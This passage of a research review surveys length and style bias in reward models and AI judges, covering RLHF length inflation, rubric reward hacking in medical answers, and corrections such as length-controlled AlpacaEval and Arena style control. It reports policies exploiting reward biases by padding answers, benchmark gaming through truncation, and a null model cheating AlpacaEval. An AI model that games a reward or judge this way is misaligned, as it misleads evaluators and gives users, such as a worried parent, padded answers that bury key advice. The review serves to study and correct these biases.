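Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four models. Human annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer in a pair was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. The jargon result fits the worked example well, because technical terms in natural answers often come with expertise. Jargon therefore helps predict which answer wins, even though people dislike it without the expertise.

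A simple skew in the training labels doesn't explain why the models preferred longer answers. The correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training data as in the controlled test, where people leaned toward short answers. Part of the models' preference may come from elsewhere, such as the language models the developers started from.

### How leading reward models do when style misleads

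Shinoda and colleagues split RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of preference pairs, by whether the better answer in each pair was longer or shorter. They also used RM-Bench, which has an Easy part, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, and a Hard part, where the worse answer does. The table gives the accuracy of three reward models.

| Reward model | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard |
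|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| INF (70 billion parameters) | 96.7% | 95.7% | 92.8% | 52.4% |

FsfairX does much worse when the better answer is shorter. Those pairs aren't simply harder, because GRM and INF do about equally well whether the better answer is shorter or longer, as the first two columns show. But passing one test of length bias doesn't make a reward model robust to style in general. GRM and INF both score at about chance on RM-Bench Hard, even though INF had the top RewardBench score in December 2025.

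A newer audit, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., September 2026), found the same weakness in five open reward models. They averaged 52.5% on RM-Bench Hard, one of three benchmarks tested, and only 32.8% on a set of Chatbot Arena votes where style and human preference conflict. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model scored 22.9%, although others in its family penalise padded mathematics. These pairs were selected for the conflict, so the figures don't describe ordinary accuracy, and style covers formatting and tone as well as length. Still, scores that far below 50% mean that style usually outweighed whatever made voters prefer the other answer.

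Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) present the third benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They took human-labeled pairs of answers and injected one irrelevant feature at a time, from a set of 12 that included length and assertive wording. They then used a strong model to check that the better answer was still better. Their bias measure counts only pairs that a judge had got right before the change, so that earlier mistakes aren't counted as bias. They found significant biases in both reward models and AI judges. The five models that Liu and colleagues tested averaged 67.0% accuracy on this benchmark.

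### Confidence and hedging

Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models score answers that start with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They used four sets of questions with known answers and measured how often each model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was smallest for DeBERTa, at 9.4 points, and largest for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, at 30.6. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one nearly three times out of four.

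It is reasonable to penalise hedging on correct answers, since needless doubt makes them less useful. But the reward models mostly penalised hedging on wrong answers too, where it is helpful. When a hedged and an unhedged response gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged one 0.7% of the time. The one clear exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred hedged wrong answers 62.6% of the time on a general knowledge dataset.

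The penalty for hedging also depended little on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer higher than the hedged one 99.7% of the time on exam questions that it ranked correctly, and 98.6% of the time on questions that it got wrong.

Confidence can also be stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from RewardBench and added a prompt that explained the scale. High scores ran from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. They tested an ordinary reward model and a DPO-trained model. When two copies of an answer differed only in the score, both models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the benchmark listed the answer as good or bad. Both models chose the bad answer much more often when it had a high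 score and the good answer had a low one.

Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain such confidence scores. The models therefore probably didn't learn this bias from direct examples, and may have carried it over from a more general preference for confident language. Fein and colleagues repeated the test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", and checked whether each reward model gave higher scores to higher stated confidence on the questions it could answer correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for DeBERTa, while a perfectly calibrated model would score close to 1.

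Leng and colleagues then asked two policies trained with PPO or DPO, and the versions of both from before that training, to rate their own confidence on common-sense questions. The earlier versions' ratings varied widely, while the trained versions' ratings were mostly near the top of the scale. That comparison alone can't show that the reward model was responsible, so they also fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good answers and low on bad ones, and ran PPO again. The new policies' stated confidence matched their accuracy better than after ordinary PPO, and they answered about as many questions correctly. On GSM8K, a Llama 3 policy's calibration error (the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell by 6.44 points, and its accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

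## How does optimising a reward make answers longer?

A length bonus that barely affects any single score can still determine how long a policy's answers become, because its effect compounds with every extra token during training.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 300, and the reference policy writes each of them half the time. The reward model gives both the same score for quality but adds 0.002 points per token, so the long answer scores 200 × 0.002 = 0.4 points higher.

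By the first section's formula for the best policy, the odds of the long answer over the short one become

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{0.4}{\beta}\right)$$

| β | Odds of the long answer | Share of long answers | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 50% | 200 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 73% | 246 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 98% | 296 |
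| 0.04 | 22,000 | Over 99.99% | 300 |

A real policy chooses among many lengths. If its starting lengths for a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the bonus is *c* points per token, the average length at the optimum rises by *cs*²/β. With *c* = 0.002 and β = 0.1, the average rises by 50 tokens if *s* is 50 tokens, and by 200 if *s* is 100. Growth therefore depends on both the bonus and how much the policy's answers already vary in length. In practice, it also depends on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how the reward varies across answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about a different source of bias.

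The other methods amplify the bonus too. Best-of-N selection with eight samples would return the 300-token answer 99.6% of the time. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group. If half the answers in a group are long, half are short and their rewards differ only by the bonus, the long answers get +1 and the short ones −1, even if the bonus were a hundred times smaller.

If the bonus is negative, the same arithmetic shortens answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness and found that it favoured shorter answers (a within-prompt correlation of about −0.3). Answers did not get longer under PPO. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen network's score as the reward and corrected it for length at four strengths. From the weakest correction to the strongest, response length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving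 Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO, but grew without limit under a richer reward that lacked a length penalty.

### How much of the reward gain came from length?

By 2023 several groups had seen RLHF lengthen answers, but most treated it as a quirk of PPO. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of PPO's success depended on it. They started from Llama models with 7 billion parameters and used three preference datasets:

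- **WebGPT** has 19,600 examples of long answers to open-ended questions, with human labels.
- **Stack** has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, labelled by upvotes.
- **RLCD** has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, under instructions designed to make one better than the other.

Researchers grouped the answers from before and after PPO into 20-token length bands and calculated the difference in average reward within each band. The weighted average of those differences is the reward gain that remains when length hardly changes.

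| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share unrelated to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The WebGPT figure is fragile because PPO lengthened those answers so much that few length bands held both old and new ones. Tripling the KL penalty kept lengths closer together and raised the share to 15%, but of a much smaller gain. Stack's share may be high partly because its length cap left answers little room to grow. The method also counts any reward for added information as a gain from length.

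### A reward that measures only length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward peaks at 1 when the answer reaches a target length *L*, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated judges built on OpenAI models compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

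| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance, so the learned reward models had no clear advantage over the formula. On WebGPT, training on the learned reward produced answers almost twice as long as training on the formula did, but the extra 112 tokens brought little or no benefit.

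On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than the length-only policy but won less often, so the judges were not simply counting words. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the policy's higher win rate. The starting model would rarely write repetitive filler, so the penalty discourages filler and pushes the policy to lengthen its answers with description instead. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation, since on RLCD they produced much longer answers and lost nearly all of the improvement.

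### Why the fixes often failed

Judges preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. An obvious remedy is **length balancing**, which discards pairs until the longer answer wins exactly half the time at every length difference, such as 20 tokens. The table shows how balancing affected the reward models and the policies trained on them.

| Dataset | Reward model accuracy | Within-prompt correlation | Policy's answers (tokens) | Win rate against ordinary PPO |
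|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 | No result | No result |
| Stack | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 | 257 → 148 | 57% |
| RLCD | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 | 94 → 82 | 44% |

Balancing worked very well on Stack, where the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's 203 tokens and judges preferred them to those from ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but left a reward model that was hardly more accurate than chance. On RLCD, the correlation remained.

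To find out why, the researchers tracked how confidently reward models scored each training pair. Confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs, so the models learned little from them. The confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including when that was wrong. The example in the previous section suggests how a length bias can remain after the dataset is balanced. The model's length bonus depends only on pairs whose preferred answer it can't predict from other features, and those pairs can still be skewed when the dataset as a whole is balanced.

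Another change to the data labelled the losing answer to a prompt as the winner over a good answer to a different prompt. This lowered the length correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without hurting accuracy. Judges preferred the resulting policy to ordinary PPO on Stack (58%), but not on RLCD (44%), where its answers were also longer than ordinary PPO's.

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO: a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, dropping long outputs from training, and subtracting points for length. Answers were usually shorter than under ordinary PPO, but never as short as the starting model's. Every run that worked ended with a lower reward than ordinary PPO, and judges preferred its answers to ordinary PPO's only 41% to 49% of the time. The length penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack, and dropping long outputs failed on Stack and RLCD, because the reward stopped rising.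 If most of the available reward comes from length, a policy that can't use length has little left to learn from. The researchers concluded that the problem came mainly from the reward model rather than PPO. DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets.

The experiments trained only policies with 7 billion parameters, although they also tested a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which was only slightly more accurate. Outputs were capped at 256 tokens, so the average of 230 on WebGPT probably understates how long the answers would have become. The judges were simulated, not human, and may have favoured length, which would make both PPO and the length-only formula look better than they are.

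The growth has continued in newer models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLHF using plain GRPO and, separately, a version that scales down the reward for longer answers. The second version matched plain GRPO's reward gains with far fewer tokens, so those gains didn't require all of the extra length.

### Rubrics can reward length without mentioning it

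Outputs can grow longer even without a learned preference model. When a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, longer reasoning may slightly raise the chance of being right, and an ordinary reward doesn't penalise the extra tokens. Li and colleagues treat this as a separate cause of longer outputs.

Rubrics offer another route. A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet. In the common form that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe, a language model checks each criterion and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. With positive weights *w*, and *g* equal to 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, the normalised reward is

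$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, so meeting one more adds 0.05 points. If a 25-token sentence meets it, the sentence adds 0.002 points per token, the same as in the worked example, even though none of the criteria is about length.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical questions. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. They classified the criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, while 8.6% rewarded avoiding something, such as a false statement. After training, answers met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the avoidance criteria, down from 51.6%.

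Three leading models then compared the trained policy with the original. With the rubric in front of them, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
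| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Some of this reversal comes from the judging instructions, which required judges to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Those standards are reasonable for medical advice, but a judge with different instructions might have given the trained policy a higher score. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, where answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

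Longer answers contained more false claims mainly because they contained more claims. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but not a higher share of false claims.

The reversal occurred even with a checker that agreed with the leading models on about 92% of criteria. Medical answers grew 2.8-fold with this checker and 4.1-fold with a weaker one. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once and present the link between inclusion criteria and length as a correlation.

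An experiment by another team supports a causal link. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same starting model and medical rubrics. After training on the ordinary rubric reward, the policy beat the original in only 10.6% of comparisons. When they changed the reward to combine rubric coverage with precision, the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, the win rate rose to 68.0%. Answers were 2.6 times shorter than under the ordinary rubric reward, with similar coverage. Because precision covers correctness as well as necessity, the improvement didn't come from brevity alone. The judge used the same instructions as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, but the new policy also beat the original under other instructions.

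### Does the length itself do the damage?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes longer answers to the way rubrics add up points. Under a weighted sum, a policy can miss the one recommendation that matters and recover the points with easy extras. To measure this, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points out of 100, while naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 and adding correct but unrequested material raised it by 22.7.

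The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model under several versions of the reward. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right for this patient. In the grouped versions, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. ProRubric, the study's proposed method, also rewrites each group and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

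| Training | Length (characters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the token limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 12,300 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
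| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |

The study calls length "the vehicle, not the cause", mainly because of the third row. Halving the token limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness. The grouped criteria did much better, even though they produced longer answers. Policies that write answers of similar length can therefore differ a good deal in how well they serve the patient, depending on what they were rewarded for.

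But the half-limit run, which the study labels "length-matched", still produced answers more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so it can't show what a weighted sum would do at 3,000 characters. Perhaps burying the key advice in 6,800 characters does most of the harm, and a further 5,000 make little difference. Changing how the points add up also recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, and all the policies that did so without a KL penalty still wrote around 10,000 characters.

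The KL runs are harder to reconcile with the study's conclusion. According to the study, a strong penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning. But judging by coverage, the two penalised runs in the table learned about equally little. The one that wrote 12,300 characters scored 27.9 for appropriateness, and the one that wrote 4,100 scored 49.3. A stronger KL penalty changes more than length, so this comparison can't prove that length lowered appropriateness, but it is a good reason not to rule that out. A cleaner test would be to shorten the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's length, keeping their main advice, and score them again.

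The study also compared ProRubric with the weighted sum under a shared limit of 2,048 tokens, and ProRubric won 83% of the decided medical comparisons. Answers could still differ in length under this limit, and some of the longer ones may have been cut off. The comparison is also between two trained policies, so it can't explain why both did worse than the untrained model on appropriateness.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as length. One user in the test set wrote only "My baby has a fever." The weighted-sum policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physicians' criteria, one of which requires that wordiness not distract from the advice to seek emergency care. If a worried parent takes too long to find the referral, the reply has failed medically as well as stylistically.

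Longer answers are not always worse, though. On writing tasks, two AI judges that were given no rubric almost always preferred the weighted-sum policy to the untrained model. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in nearly 99% of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in about 90%. The trained policy's science answers were more complete but also more repetitive, and the judges weighed these qualities differently.

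## How can models be compared fairly when their answers differ in length?

If judges favour longer answers, a developer can raise a model's leaderboard rank by making it wordier. The simplest protection is to compare only pairs of answers of about the same length. But this length matching discards most of the data when one model usually writes more, a problem that also affected the length bands of Singhal and colleagues. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use all the answers and correct for length afterwards, or to fix the length in advance.

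### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of chat assistants in which the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. An AI judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval at first did not correct for the judge's bias toward longer answers, because people had shown similar biases in its developers' data. After it became a public leaderboard, wordier models could gain more from the judge's bias than they probably would have from people's.

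Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice between an answer *z* from model *m* and one from baseline *b*, for each prompt *x*:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

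The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the instruction term, γ describes how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ lets models respond differently to that difficulty. The length term divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and passes the result through tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, so the first few extra sentences change the term much more than the last few. The coefficient φ sets how strongly the judge's choices depend on length for this model.

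Dubois and colleagues estimate γ once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model never changes existing scores.

When the two answers are equally long, the tanh is zero. The length-controlled win rate is what the regression predicts in that case:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

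Suppose two models are equally good, so the model and instruction terms are both zero, and suppose φ is 0.5. If the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.5 × tanh(1), or about 0.38. Since σ(0.38) is 0.59, the regression predicts a 59% win rate. Setting the length term to zero brings the prediction back to 50%. At two standard deviations, the predicted win rate would be only 62%.

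The same step raises the scores of models that write short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers a little over half as long as the baseline's, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places. One open model built on Mistral wrote longer answers than the baseline, and its win rate fell from 33.2% to 29.7%, which moved it down eight places. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that those models had exploited the judge's bias.

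### How well the correction works

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told several models to answer in as much detail as possible, or as concisely as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table shows how each model's win rate, in percent, changed between concise and detailed answers. All the models are from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are outdated, but the pattern still shows how the method behaves.

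| Model | Raw: concise → detailed | Length-controlled: concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.9 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 23.2 | 21.6 → 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 24.6 | 23.0 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 18.2 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 12.8 | 15.8 → 22.0 |

Changing one line of the prompt to ask for concise or detailed answers could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, but its length-controlled win rate by less than 10. Length control reduced the range most for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. Claude 2.1's range fell only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. However, these weaker models have higher scores overall with length control, so the same change in points is a smaller share of the score. As a share of the score, the average variation across concise, ordinary and detailed answers fell from about 25% to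 10%. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a model that tries to give more detail usually adds some content too.

Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models that appeared on both, though the improvement isn't quite conclusive (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also lean towards verbose answers, so the closer match suggests that length affected the raw score more than it affected those voters. The match can't show that the controlled score is free of length bias.

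### A guard against deliberate truncation

The regression makes a new kind of gaming possible. A developer could cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers would then nearly always lose, while the full-length ones would nearly always win. The fitted length term would account for the losses, so the regression would predict a high win rate at equal length.

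When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which attributes bad results to the model term first and only the remainder to the length term. The manipulated score dropped to 12.2%, while the scores of unmanipulated models barely changed. The penalty is only a partial fix, since 12.2% is still more than three times the raw win rate.

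They also compared their method with two simpler ones. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. A length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one on prompts where the model wrote more than the baseline and one on prompts where it wrote less.

| Measure | Correlation with Arena | Variation across prompts | Points gained by truncation |
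|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Length balancing is easy to exploit by truncating answers, because the few that are still longer than the baseline's are all strong and count for half of the score.

### What length control removes, and what it misses

Like the regression that Stiennon and colleagues fitted to summaries, this one removes real benefits of length. When a model often adds useful advice, the regression attributes some of the benefit to φ, and setting the length term to zero removes that part. Hu and colleagues found that much of GPT-4's preference for longer answers came from the information in them, so the loss could be considerable. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user wants an equal-length comparison. They also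 tested it only on fairly simple English instructions with one judging prompt.

Changing the length of a model's answers can still change its length-controlled win rate. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) varied the word limit in prompts to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model they had trained to obey such limits. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. At the best length, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a commercial model. Part of the increase from 23% to 29% may reflect better answers, because a model can give more useful information in 200 words than in 20. But a developer can also raise the score by searching for the best length, without improving the model.

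Length control can't make up for a judge that is easily fooled. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant text to every prompt, could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, so the correction inflated its score further by giving it credit for being short.

Training can also fit a judge's taste without any intent to game the benchmark. In *RainbowPO* (2024), Zhao, Winata and colleagues used a variant of DPO to raise an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate from 22.92% to 51.66%. The training more likely taught the model things other than length that the judge likes than made it a slightly better assistant than GPT-4 Turbo, which is the literal reading of the score. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of AI judges in alignment benchmarks, found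 that the judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### Putting the limit in the prompt

Yuan and colleagues argue that many prompts have no correct response length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the reader is on a phone or writing an essay. They propose adding a maximum word count to the prompt.

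One evaluation set a length limit for each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts. The limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and that answer also served as the baseline. An answer over the limit lost automatically, so a model couldn't gain from extra length. An AI judge, which didn't see the limit, compared the remaining answers with the baseline.

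The table gives results for models from 2024. The third column of figures is each win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit, and the last column is the length-controlled win rate on ordinary AlpacaEval.

| Model | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% | 55.0% |
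| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% | 22.9% |

By win rate, Llama 3 70B comes first and GPT-4 Turbo second to last, because GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit about half the time. Among answers within the limit, the models rank in the same order as on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The percentages for those answers are rough, since each model may have kept to the limit on prompts that were easier for it. Still, the two approaches seem to agree on answer quality, and a stated limit also tests whether a model follows instructions. An answer one word over the limit scores no better than one that is three pages long.

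Yuan and colleagues also developed a way to train models to obey limits, called length-instruction fine-tuning, or LIFT. It makes new preference pairs out of old ones. Suppose a judge preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one:

1. With a limit of 210 words, both answers comply, and the 200-word answer remains the winner.
2. With a limit chosen at random between 120 and 200 words, such as 150, the longer answer breaks the limit and the 120-word answer becomes the winner.

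If the judge had preferred the shorter answer, that answer would stay the winner in both cases. The method skips pairs whose lengths differ by fewer than ten words. The researchers then trained models with DPO on the old and new pairs together and called the result LIFT-DPO. The same long answer wins under one length limit and loses under another, so the policy can't do well by always favoring long answers or always favoring short ones.

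The researchers started from 3,200 human-written pairs, and the preferred answer was longer in 59% of them. After ordinary DPO on those pairs, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters exceeded the length limit on 65.8% of prompts. After LIFT-DPO it did so on 7.1%, and its win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.6%. With the limits cut to a tenth of their original size, the ordinary DPO model exceeded them almost every time, while the LIFT-DPO model did so less than 10% of the time. A version of DPO with a length penalty produced shorter answers but could not adjust them to a requested length.

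The gain was much smaller for a Llama 3 model that already obeyed most limits, whose win rate went from 25.1% to 25.6%. On prompts without a limit, the length-controlled win rate rose for three of the four models compared with ordinary DPO, but fell from 23.3% to 20.5% for the chat version of Llama 2. The method covers only maximum lengths in one fixed wording, so it doesn't teach a model to write at least 500 words or to judge for itself how much a reader needs.

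### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena can't tell its visitors how long answers should be, because they ask whatever they like. It ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, giving each a strength β. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a version that adds style to the same regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top Z\big)$$

Here *Z* holds the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. The method divides each difference by the two answers' combined total for that feature and then normalises it, so that the four can be compared. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33 before normalising) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, the coefficients γ are the same for every model, so a developer who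 manipulates one model's answers can hardly change them.

LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of controls:

| Controls | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

If one unit of the normalised length difference is one standard deviation, a coefficient of 0.249 means that being one standard deviation longer raises an answer's win rate in an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. Length mattered far more than formatting. Adding the formatting controls lowered the length coefficient by only about 7%, so Arena voters' preference for long answers was not mainly a preference for lists and bold type. But the coefficient for lists was more than three times as large when the regression left out length, which suggests that part of the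 apparent preference for lists was a preference for length.

In the August 2024 ranking, the correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These changes show how much of a small model's rank could come from presentation. LMSYS warned that its analysis relies on votes people happened to cast, so the measured effect of length could still reflect differences in quality. For example, a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

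Style control has since become part of the main ranking. The *Chatbot Arena* page on LLM Reference, a site that tracks leaderboards, lists it as the default view of the text ranking of 28 October 2026. The search ranking, however, has used the ordinary Bradley-Terry model without style control since August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. A separate ranking of agents, opened in June 2026, uses behaviour such as retries and file downloads as well as votes.

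LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to control for emojis and emotional tone, after newer models started to sound more expressive. In May 2026 Arena added two corrections for votes collected during ordinary chats, one for a preference for the answer on the left and one for whether a model comes from the same company as the earlier replies.

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, opened a rival leaderboard in September 2025 that controls for length, formatting and loading time. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the one it was compared with won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from first place to fourth.

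Controlling for loading time is harder to justify. Users preferred slower answers, and Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason before they answer are slow, and Scale AI found that the reasoning helped on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th, and part of that drop may be a penalty for giving better answers.

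### Pairs in which the wrong answer is longer

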